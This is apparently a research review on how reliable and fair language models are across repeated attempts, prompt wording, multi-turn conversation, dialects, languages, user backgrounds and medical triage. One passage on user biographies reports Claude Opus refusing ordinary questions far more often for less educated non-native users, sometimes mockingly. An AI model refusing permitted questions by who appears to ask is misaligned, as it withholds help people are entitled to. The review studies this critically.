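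Asking GPT-6.2 Astra the same question again is a poor way to find its mistakes, since it will usually be wrong again. A slightly different question of the same kind is a better check. A second model may not help either, because different models often fail the same prompt. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Weaker models are less consistent. GPT-6 Luna answered 85.4% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts (pass@4) but only 60.9% correctly all four times (pass^4), so repeating a question would expose more of its errors.

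These scores measure performance on known weak spots, so error rates on everyday questions are probably lower. During development, every prompt had to make at least one model fail in four attempts. The researchers finished collecting prompts before 16 of the 18 models came out, so they did not select prompts for those models' own failures.

People make mistakes on these questions too. Four people tried each original prompt with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and a family stayed in the final set only if at least three of them solved its original. Individuals' answers to the originals in the final set were correct 90.8% of the time, which is below the leading models' accuracy on one attempt. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated attempts, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

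### Consistency on text alone

Claude Fable 5.2 attributed about 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, and a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed 72% to them. The text-only results are more relevant to a language system. The top nine models got all 16 attempts right in 83% to 97% of text-only families, compared with 64% to 89% of families with images. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in about 97% of text-only families and 89% of those with images.

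These results depend on how much a model reasons before it answers, which developers can usually set. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, most of them text only, GPT-6.2 Astra's family pass^4 fell from 98.3% at the highest reasoning setting tested to 57.2% at the low setting. Its single-attempt accuracy across the whole test fell only from 97.8% to 94.9%. A company that looked only at average accuracy could choose the cheaper low setting and lose a lot of consistency without noticing.

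Some of the remaining errors resemble those caused by shortcuts that older models learned from their training data. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. The smallest models also made mistakes in simple text procedures. In 42 of 132 such failures, the model worked out the correct result step by step but then gave a different final answer.

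### Prompt wording and format

The largest effects of exact wording on models come from older systems. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes tests in which small format changes moved the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by up to 76 percentage points. Such extreme cases were far from typical, as GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points across 53 tasks. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes another large study, in which paraphrases changed both the scores and the ranking of 20 models.

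A newer test controls for something that earlier comparisons could confuse with format, namely the length of the prompt. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) puts the same questions inside five kinds of "wrapper", which are instructions meant to change only the form of the answer. It pads every prompt to a fixed number of characters. The index is then

highest accuracy with any wrapper − lowest accuracy with any wrapper

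A second index does the same for the share of answers that software can read. Across 140,000 responses from four models on seven tasks, sensitivity differed sharply between models. A developer who finds that one model stays consistent when the format changes can't assume that its replacement will too.

The order of facts in a prompt can also matter. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked three models to predict how 340 real people had answered survey questions about vaccines, given six facts about each person, including their political party. They measured agreement with the real answers on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On a question about federal oversight, putting the party first raised agreement by 0.16 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The change for Gemini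 3 Flash was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

Huang and Lee also sent each description to the models ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave nearly identical predictions each time, with consistency scores of at least 0.97 out of 1. GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.60 on the question of whether vaccines are safe. Consistent predictions could still be inaccurate. On the vaccine question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% of the people would doubt that vaccines are safe, but only 4% did.

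### How much of the variation comes from scoring?

Some of the variation that researchers have attributed to models comes from the scoring method. Many tests check for an exact string, so they may accept "heart attack" and reject "myocardial infarction". Others compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options instead of checking its written answer. A model's score can therefore fall when a new prompt changes how it phrases a correct answer.

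In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the answers by the usual rigid methods and then had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. With rigid scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models was also much more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

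Rigid scoring can also be remedied without a language model. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as those from the language-model judge.

This is strong evidence that earlier studies exaggerated how much average accuracy depends on wording. It is weaker evidence that individual answers stay the same, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each set. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. This share was 12% for short factual questions and 48% for very hard science questions. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random variation can explain little of these changes.

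Rigid scoring can also be the right test. A program that passes a model's output to a database may reject an answer that any person would accept. An answer the program can't read is a failure for the company running it, so it makes sense to measure separately whether answers are machine-readable and whether they are accurate.

### Questions spread over several messages

People often begin with a vague request and add details later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether language models are less accurate when they receive the same information gradually instead of all at once. They took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving word problems and summarising documents, and split each into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

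One of the problems asks how long someone needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. If only the last message mentions the melting, a model may already have answered "three hours" and then has to change its answer.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model received it all at once. Splitting the instruction had also changed its wording, so the researchers tested the same pieces as a list in a single message. Models then kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording explains only a small part of the drop.

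Each model attempted each task ten times. Laban and Hayashi call a model's 90th-percentile score its aptitude, and the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles its unreliability. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%. For a typical instruction, the gap between a good run and a bad one was about 50 points. Making output less random narrowed this gap greatly for single messages but much less in conversation, where about 30 points remained.

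The models often guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early and then relied on it. Repeating the user's earlier messages helped only partly, as GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks show.

| How GPT-4o received the task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole instruction at once | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 |
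| One piece per message, then a final message with all the pieces | 76.6 |

Real users may be easier or harder to follow than the simulated one. They seldom split a request into so many parts, but the problem also appeared when GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received an instruction in just two parts. Real users may also leave out a detail, whereas the simulated user had every detail to give.

Newer models still lose accuracy in this kind of test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used 627 instructions from the same six kinds of task in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. Accuracy fell least for GPT-5.6 Luna (13.7 points) and most for Qwen3-14B (22.4 points). Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions, but its accuracy fell more than GPT-5.6 Luna's.

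They then replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and asked for the final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers but made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that involved giving commands to other software and fell by 13 points on coding, where earlier drafts are often useful. Some of these changes would have happened on any second attempt. But in a smaller check with Qwen3-14B, removing the old replies improved the results much more than a plain retry did. A model's own earlier mistakes are therefore part of the cause, but deleting all its replies can also remove useful work.

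Looking up documents doesn't remove the problem. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models on questions that require several facts. Without any documents, answer quality was 17% lower in conversation than with the full question. With a search system, it was 11.7% lower when the system searched with all the user's messages and 16.3% lower when it used only the latest one. A message such as "that film came out in the 1990s" contains little information for a search system to use.

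In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models have the necessary ability but the communication breaks down. Adding a step that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions significantly reduces the losses. This is consistent with the models' good results when they get all the pieces in one message. It also makes the problem look more fixable, though users of products without this step still get the worse answers.

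Conversations based on real questions show a similar decline, but the cause is harder to identify. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses exchanges built from patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. The follow-up questions may be harder, and there is no single-message version of the same questions for comparison.

### Long inputs

A long input can lower accuracy because the model can't find the relevant passage, because other passages interfere, or because of the length itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tries to isolate the effect of length by replacing the irrelevant text with blank space. With 30,000 tokens of blank space (a token is a word or part of a word), the performance of two open models still fell by at least 7% on every task, and by 48% in the worst case. The performance of GPT-4o,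 Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 fell less.

A November 2026 reply, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, questions whether such experiments measure the effect of length. It examines a related method called masking, which hides the extra text from the model but leaves the remaining words in their original positions. This creates a large gap between positions, of a kind absent from the model's training. In a test of finding information in 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 96% to 99% when neutral filler text was visible and 48% to 54% when the same text was masked.

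Blank space is also an unusual input. On MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of ordinary neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. These experiments used small models, but they give good reason to doubt that length alone causes most of the loss in accuracy.

The effect of a long context depends heavily on the task. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) added irrelevant text while keeping the passages that contain the answer. Accuracy stayed fairly stable when the answer was in one place, but fell substantially when the model had to combine facts from several places. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. The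 leading models did well on several of the basic tasks, but performance fell sharply as the tasks became harder. A model that can find one sentence in a long contract may therefore still fail to notice that two clauses conflict.

### When real people type the questions

Most of these tests use prompts written by researchers or other models. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), people used a chatbot to answer questions from MMLU and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The study covers 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and its full dataset contains 7,336 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also recorded how well the people and the models each did alone.

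Models' accuracy on the usual test, which requires single-letter answers, differed by an average of 21 percentage points from the accuracy of people using them. When the models could answer freely, the difference fell to 10 points, so about half of the original difference came from the answer format.

On mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Users sometimes left out parts of the question or made it ambiguous. They also caught some of the chatbot's mistakes, which helped more with the weaker Llama model. As a result, GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank from 25 points when the models worked alone to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 points when they first tried the question themselves.

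Accuracy can fall much further when people have to decide which details to tell a model. In a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to read descriptions of medical situations and say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever sources they liked. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right kind of care in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures, people using the models did no better than the control group.

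## Which users get worse answers?

Most of the accuracy losses described so far are averages, so they could fall evenly on all users or mainly on a few groups. Studies of unequal performance compare people who differ in dialect, accent, language or fluency, or in what they tell a system about themselves. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 3 percentage points between two dialects of English, but one older open model scored 37 points lower in a set of African languages than in English.

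### Dialect

Most of the research on dialect concerns African American English (AAE), which some studies call African American Vernacular English. AAE has its own consistent grammar. For example, "he be walking to school" means that he regularly walks there, and "she happy" leaves out the "is" that Standard American English requires.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) gave eight models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and in African American English (AAE), with about 300 problems in each of four areas (mathematics, logic, planning and algorithms). All eight were less accurate overall on the AAE versions. The table shows the results for five of them when they used step-by-step reasoning.

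| Model | Standard American English | AAE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | −3.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | −4.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | −1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | −5.7 |

GPT-5.5's error rate rose about 3 points between the two dialects, from 8.9% to 12.0%, which means about a third more wrong answers. More accurate models don't always have smaller gaps. Gemma 3 27B lost only 1.6 points, although it got far more problems wrong than GPT-5.5 in both dialects.

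Speakers of other dialects face similar gaps. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) describes EnDive, a benchmark covering five underrepresented English dialects and 12 datasets, on which models consistently did worse than on standard English. It also describes consistent gaps for Indian English in conversation, and commercial translation systems that handle expressions from central Vietnam poorly.

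Many dialect tests use software rules to convert standard text into dialect, and they probably understate the drop in accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) cites a study in which rule-based AAE features reduced accuracy considerably less than rewrites by people did.

### Recognising a dialect, using it and judging it

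De Timmerman and colleagues also tested whether models that recognise AAE use it themselves. They took 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini whether each one contained any of five grammatical features, such as the "be" in "he be walking". Their measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real features that a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Gemini's best score was 0.91 with reasoning and 0.69 without it, and GPT-4.1 mini's best was 0.65. An older, much smaller model trained specifically for the task scored 0.73.

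The models then wrote the next turn of each conversation. All of them used less African American English (AAE) than the human speakers. Gemini with reasoning used the least, although it was the best at recognising AAE.

When models do write in AAE, they often get it wrong. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared real interviews with African Americans to interviews invented by three older models. Llama 3 8B used the habitual "be" only 14% as often as people did. The invented interviews also relied on stereotypes, with many accounts of poverty, gangs and absent fathers.

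A reply in standard English isn't necessarily worse for speakers of African American English (AAE). De Timmerman and colleagues cite evidence that AAE speakers rate chatbots less favourably the more AAE features the chatbots use. Accuracy on matched problems is therefore better evidence of the quality of help than the dialect of the reply is.

*DialectLLM* (2026) found that even Claude Opus 4.1 struggled to identify and generate English dialects. The paper argues that a model can't reliably understand a request if it can't tell whether the user is writing Canadian, Nigerian or Philippine English. That claim is too strong, because a model may solve a problem without being able to name the dialect, just as people often follow directions from a stranger whose accent they can't place.

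Models can also judge people by their dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. Each pair had an original tweet in African American English (AAE) and a standard English version with the same intent. The AAE tweets got worse ratings, and the difference grew when a model rated both versions side by side. Naming the dialects in the prompt tended to increase it further. The side-by-side increase did not appear consistently in other versions of Llama.

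Rating a tweet is different from answering a user's question, but the result matters to organisations that use a model to rank job applications or essays. If they check for bias by having the model score one text at a time, they may underestimate the bias that appears when it compares texts.

### Speech

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

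If someone says "she happy" and the system writes "she is happy", it adds one word to a two-word sentence, so the word error rate is 50%.

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems on more than 2,000 matched utterances. The word error rate was roughly twice as high for speakers of African American English, as Mojarad and Tang (2026) recount in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*. The gap was just as large when people said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or topic can't explain it.

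Speech systems have since grown much larger. OpenAI trained Whisper, for example, on 680,000 hours of labelled speech. But Mojarad and Tang cite a 2026 evaluation of 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, which found that the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking. They also cite evidence that Whisper is more accurate on North American accents than on British and Australian ones.

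One study used recordings of 223 speakers of African American English (AAE) to find out which features of the dialect cause errors in five speech recognition systems. Leaving out "is" or "are" affected the error rate for a whole utterance more than shortening the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test". Shortening a word mainly affected the transcription of that word. When both features occurred together, their combined effect was the sum of their separate effects, although the results don't rule out a moderate interaction.

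Larger or better-trained versions of the same system made fewer errors overall, but they did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. So a company could truthfully report a falling error rate while AAE speakers remained at the same disadvantage. Errors in a transcript also carry over to any system that uses it, so a voice assistant would serve AAE speakers worse even if its language model treated all dialects equally. Some AAE speakers already change how they speak to be understood.

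### Languages other than English

The gaps between languages can be much larger than those between dialects. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared models on seven tasks, including mathematics, reading comprehension and translation. It tested them in English and 14 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Wolof. Four of the models had almost the same average score in English.

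| Model | English | Average for African languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |

These models score about the same in English but differ in other languages. They date from 2024 and 2025, and the improvement from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 suggests that newer models may do better.

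The size of the gap depends on the task and the language. For GPT-4.1, it was 3.4 points in classifying what a request was for, but 22.5 points in mathematics. Models generally did best in Swahili and poorly in Wolof. In a separate test, GPT-4o often failed to reply in the user's language when prompted in Fon, Tigrinya or Oromo, and in many cases replied in English instead.

Some of the measured gap may come from flaws in the tests. Azime and colleagues attribute low translation scores in Yoruba partly to known problems in FLORES, a collection of translated sentences that researchers have used to build several other tests. A model could lose marks for a correct answer if the reference translation is wrong.

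*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) compared three leading models with people on reading comprehension in 12 languages and found that the models were less accurate. The models did better in languages that resemble Spanish, while resemblance to English made little difference or went with lower accuracy. This suggests that performance depends on more than the amount of training text, which would be expected to favor English and its close relatives.

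### Writing in a second language

Many people write to chatbots in English although it isn't their first language. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real requests written in Chinese into English, each at several levels of fluency. A second model scored every version from 1 to 4 on content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). Then 34 open models responded to 5,000 of these requests, and another model rated the responses from 1 to 5.

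More fluent requests generally got better responses. A one-point rise in a fluency score was associated with a response 0.04 to 0.14 points better, depending on the score, while a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. If the effect is the same at every level, moving from the bottom to the top of the most influential fluency score corresponds to a gain of about 0.42 points, twice that of the tenfold increase in size.

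The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but they did copy weak organisation and limited vocabulary. This is a particular problem for people who use a chatbot to make up for limited English, perhaps in a job application.

These results are less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. A model wrote the less fluent requests, and the ratings of the responses correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.55). The pattern was also uneven. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse responses.

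### What users say about themselves

A model may also respond differently depending on who appears to be asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this by placing a short biography of a user before each multiple-choice question. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. The paper tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science questions from SciQ.

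On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they were given no user biography. The effects were smaller on SciQ, where Claude Opus was clearly less accurate for less educated users but GPT-4's drops in accuracy were not statistically significant. Overall, accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

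Country mattered less on its own. Among highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no significant differences. Claude Opus was less accurate for Iranian users on both sets of questions, but more accurate for Chinese users than it was without a biography. The losses were larger and more widespread when the biographies described less educated people.

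Some of the lost accuracy came from refusals. Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The refusal rates of the other two models did not increase. About 44% of Claude Opus's refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language, such as an imitation of broken English, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Claude Opus also refused some users' questions about subjects such as nuclear power and anatomy but answered the same questions correctly for others.

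This is strong evidence that a stated background can change an answer, because the question was the same each time and had a fixed correct answer. The size of the effect in ordinary use is less clear, because models wrote most of the biographies, some of which were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. However, chatbots that remember earlier conversations may have similar details about their users.

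The results are from 2024 and the models are several generations old, so the refusal rates may not hold for current chatbots. Zhou and colleagues' experiment is newer, but it changed how requests were written and did not state anyone's background, so it doesn't show whether current models still react to a biography this way.

### Tone and gender in medical advice

Differences in how patients describe their symptoms can change the care that a model recommends. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, collected 800 descriptions of patients, including rewrites that changed the patient's gender, the style or the format. Four models and 36 medical students answered three yes-or-no questions about them:

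- Should the patient manage the problem at home?
- Should the patient see a clinician?
- Does the patient need a test, a referral or another medical resource?

In *MedPerturb*, the models recommended care at home much less often than the students did, and were more likely to change their recommendations when the gender or style changed. The students were more sensitive to format, and recommended fewer tests and more care at home when they read AI-generated summaries or dialogues. The paper compares choices without an agreed correct answer, so it can't show whose recommendations were better.

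*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, presents a larger benchmark that uses physicians' decisions as the correct answers. It turns 1,954 cases into 6,232 scenarios. The cases include Reddit posts, cancer cases with a patient's message, and examination questions. Ten physicians, with an average of 12 years' experience, provided 7,356 annotations covering 671 of the cases. Five models gave 226,191 responses to the same three questions.

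GPT-4o wrote up to four new versions of each case. Two swapped or removed the patient's gender, after the researchers had excluded cases where it might matter medically, such as pregnancies. For cases containing a patient's own words, GPT-4o also wrote a "colourful" version, which added words like "really" and "very", and an "uncertain" version, which added words like "maybe" and "I think". Three physicians judged each original case, and their majority decision became the correct answer for all its versions. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

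On the original cases, GPT-4o's accuracy was 91.7% and individual physicians' was 90.5%. This comparison favours the physicians because their own votes helped determine the correct answers. When the cases had a colourful tone, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by 10.1 points, and the physicians' dropped by about 5 points on the same kinds of case. Some of the physicians' drop is expected because those who read the new versions had no vote on the correct answers.

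The table gives average changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The last column covers only cases where the physicians' majority decision was the same for the original and new versions.

| | Accuracy on original cases | Change with gender rewrites | Change with tone rewrites | Change where physicians' majority held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | −2.2 | −5.7 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.4 | −10.9 | −3.6 |
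| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −10.4 | −18.5 | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −2.2 | −8.2 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −15.0 | −15.4 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −3.3 | −2.4 | −1.3 |

The tone rewrites reduced accuracy more than the gender rewrites did for every model except MedGemma, though DeepSeek's two figures are almost equal. The tone column slightly overstates the effect because its baseline includes cases without a patient's own words, and those cases were easier on average. For DeepSeek and Llama, balanced accuracy fell more with the gender rewrites than with the tone rewrites. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to cases where the right answer is yes and cases where it is no.

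The last column includes only cases where the physicians' majority decision did not change, to address the possibility that a rewrite accidentally changed the medical facts. The physicians' stability there is partly a result of this selection. But the models still lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points on those cases. MedGemma changed least, and it was also the least accurate to begin with.

Uncertain wording in a patient's message could lead models to recommend more care or less. One patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch, and neither the physicians nor any of the models recommended a test. When the message sounded less certain, all five models recommended one. Another patient had had trouble swallowing for a week, and the physicians recommended a visit and a test or other resource for both versions of the message. With the uncertain wording, four of the models stopped recommending a visit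 or any resource.

Swapping a patient's gender can change the advice without leaving one group worse off than the other, if it changes as many answers for men as for women. Most differences in accuracy between female and male patients were not statistically significant, although MedGemma was consistently less accurate for women when deciding whether they should see a clinician. Tone would create a gap between groups if some groups write in these styles more often. *MedPerturb* cites research that links such styles to underrepresented patients and to lower-quality care. All five models in the larger benchmark date from 2024 or 2025, so its figures may not apply to newer ones.

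### Three possible causes

A group may get worse answers because the training data contains too little of its language. The model may also infer who the user is and change its answer accordingly, or the group may ask harder questions.

Differences in question difficulty can produce a gap even if a system treats everyone identically. Suppose a system gets 90% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, whoever asks. If 80% of one group's questions are easy, the system is right 86% of the time for that group. If only 40% of another group's questions are easy, it is right 78% of the time. The second group gets worse answers, but changing how the system handles dialect would not help.

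Different tests can rule out different causes.

| Design | What could explain a gap |
|---|---|
| Compare answers to different groups' own questions | Any of the three causes |
| Put the same problem in two dialects | Too little training data, or inferred identity |
| Keep the question fixed and change the stated background | The model's reaction to identity |
| Train otherwise identical models on different amounts of a dialect, then give them the same test | Too little training data |

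Harder questions cannot explain the differences found with Yang's problems or with the identical phrases in the 2020 speech study. Zhou and colleagues' experiment rules out that explanation less completely, because its content score covers how relevant and well developed the ideas in a request are, and a low-scoring request may give the model less useful information. In the triage benchmark, the physicians' judgements provide a partial check on whether a rewrite changed the case.

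Plenty of indirect evidence suggests that training data matters. Mojarad and Tang cite a finding that AAE makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in open training collections, and that common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream English. Yang found that nine open models were worse at predicting AAE text. On average, they gave each token of an AAE problem about 57% of the probability they gave a token of the standard version.

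Across the 14 African languages, Azime and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.85 between the amount of web text in a language and GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying topics, relative to its accuracy in English. For translation, the correlation was 0.64. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) similarly found that, when models formed plurals in several languages, the size of a language's community predicted accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar.

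None of this proves that more data would close the gaps, because languages with more speakers may also have better tests and get more attention from developers. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish speech recognition in which training data balanced across dialects still led to unequal performance.

The way a trained model splits text into tokens is also unlikely to be the main cause of the accuracy gap. Models usually need more tokens for AAE, but when Yang made nine models read every problem one character at a time, the gap widened for five and narrowed for four.

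Unusual-looking text alone doesn't explain the gap either. On the same problems, AAE reduced accuracy by 3.1 points, while random character changes and translations into other languages reduced it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. The models may have learned too little AAE, or they may have responded differently to people who use it. Yang did not train any models on different data, so the experiments can't show which explanation is right.

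Poole-Dayan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a user's identity can change a model's answer. The evidence for dialect is weaker. Yang could tell more than 99% of the time, from a model's internal activity, whether a problem was in African American English (AAE) or standard English. The model therefore has the information needed to treat AAE speakers differently, but this doesn't show that the information affects its answers.

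A better test would vary the dialect and the stated identity separately. Researchers could write each problem in both AAE and standard English, then test each version twice, telling the model once that the user normally speaks AAE and once that the user normally speaks standard English. If accuracy fell whenever the model was told that the user speaks AAE, even on problems in standard English, the model would be reacting to identity. If accuracy fell only on problems written in AAE, regardless of the stated identity, unfamiliar language would be the more likely cause.

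## Does making a model robust make it fair?

A model that gave everyone the right answer, however they worded the question, would be both robust and fair. Real models fall short of this. Making them more robust sometimes makes them fairer too, but not always. A model can be much more robust for one group than for another, and a model that gives the same answer every time it is run on a prompt can still change its judgement when a name in the prompt changes.

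### People as edited versions of one another

The argument that robustness and fairness are linked starts with individual fairness. Under Dwork and colleagues' definition, two people's outcomes may differ no more than the people themselves differ in ways relevant to the task. If two job applications are identical except that one is from Daniel and the other from Imran, and the name is irrelevant to the job, both must get the same outcome. A tester can check this by changing the name and seeing whether the output changes, which is also how robustness tests work. Individual fairness is therefore a form of stability, since the output must stay the same when an edit changes only details irrelevant to the task.

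This argument covers only the edits that a model can withstand. A model may handle every typing error and still change its output when a name changes. Robustness and fairness overlap most in dialect, because a sentence in African American English (AAE) is a rewording of the standard English version and also a clue to who wrote it. Training a model to handle that rewording should help AAE speakers directly, while training it to handle typing errors may not help them at all.

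### Scores that rise together

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) measured fairness by editing text. They tested 30 models on 16 core tasks, including question answering, summarising and detecting toxic comments. They introduced changes such as typing errors to score robustness, and changed dialect, gender terms and names to score fairness. Both scores are worst-case accuracies, so a model does well only if it handles every edited version of a question.

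Liang and colleagues found that accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across all the tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored best on all three measures, and a model from Anthropic was in the top three on each. These were the only two large models in the comparison whose developers had trained them to follow instructions. The researchers suggest that this training has broad advantages, which would explain why the scores rose together.

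The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fairness score is a kind of accuracy. As with robust accuracy, a model can score higher than another after the edits even if the edits lowered its score more. People who write in the edited style would be better off with that model, but it doesn't necessarily treat people more equally.

The most accurate model on a task was not always the most robust or the fairest. On questions about stories, TNLG v2, a very large model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had the third-highest accuracy at 72.6%, but this fell to 38.9% after edits to test robustness.

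Where the data identified groups, all the models generally showed consistent performance gaps. One test used 50,000 tweets from areas with a high share of African American residents and 50,000 from areas with a high share of White residents. It measured how many bits a model needs to encode each byte of text; fewer bits mean better prediction. Even the best model on this test, Meta's OPT (175B), needed 1.506 bits for the White sample and 2.114 for the African American one, about 40% more.

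High accuracy was even associated with more stereotyping on one test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Some BBQ questions describe two people and ask, for example, which one stole something, without giving enough information to tell, so the right answer is that it can't be known. Of the models HELM tested, the three most accurate on BBQ were the only ones whose wrong answers to such questions leaned towards common social prejudices.

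Newer models handle these questions much better. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on BBQ questions that combine race with gender or with social class. The models generally did well when the text did not contain the answer. When it did, the models were more accurate on the race and class questions if the answer fitted a stereotype, but five of the six were more accurate on the race and gender questions if the answer went against one. The models also varied in how consistently they answered repeated questions, and none was reliably both fair and consistent.

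### Four combinations

A model can have either robustness or individual fairness without the other. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness*, searched for examples of this in four older text classifiers. They took pairs of texts that differ only in words for an attribute such as gender, race or religion. They then replaced other words with synonyms, chosen separately for each text, and looked for edits that made the model wrong, inconsistent or both.

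One pair describes a 28-year-old woman who works 40 hours a week in protective services. The model has to predict whether she earns more than $50,000 a year, which she doesn't. One version gives her race as Black and the other as "Amer-Indian-Eskimo", a category from the census data. The model was right about both versions in the original wording. Edits such as replacing "Female" with "Lady" and "0" with "nil" produced the other three results.

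| Combination | Prediction for the Black woman | Prediction for the "Amer-Indian-Eskimo" woman |
|---|---|---|
| Robust and fair | $50,000 or less (right) | $50,000 or less (right) |
| Robust but biased | $50,000 or less (right) | More than $50,000 (wrong) |
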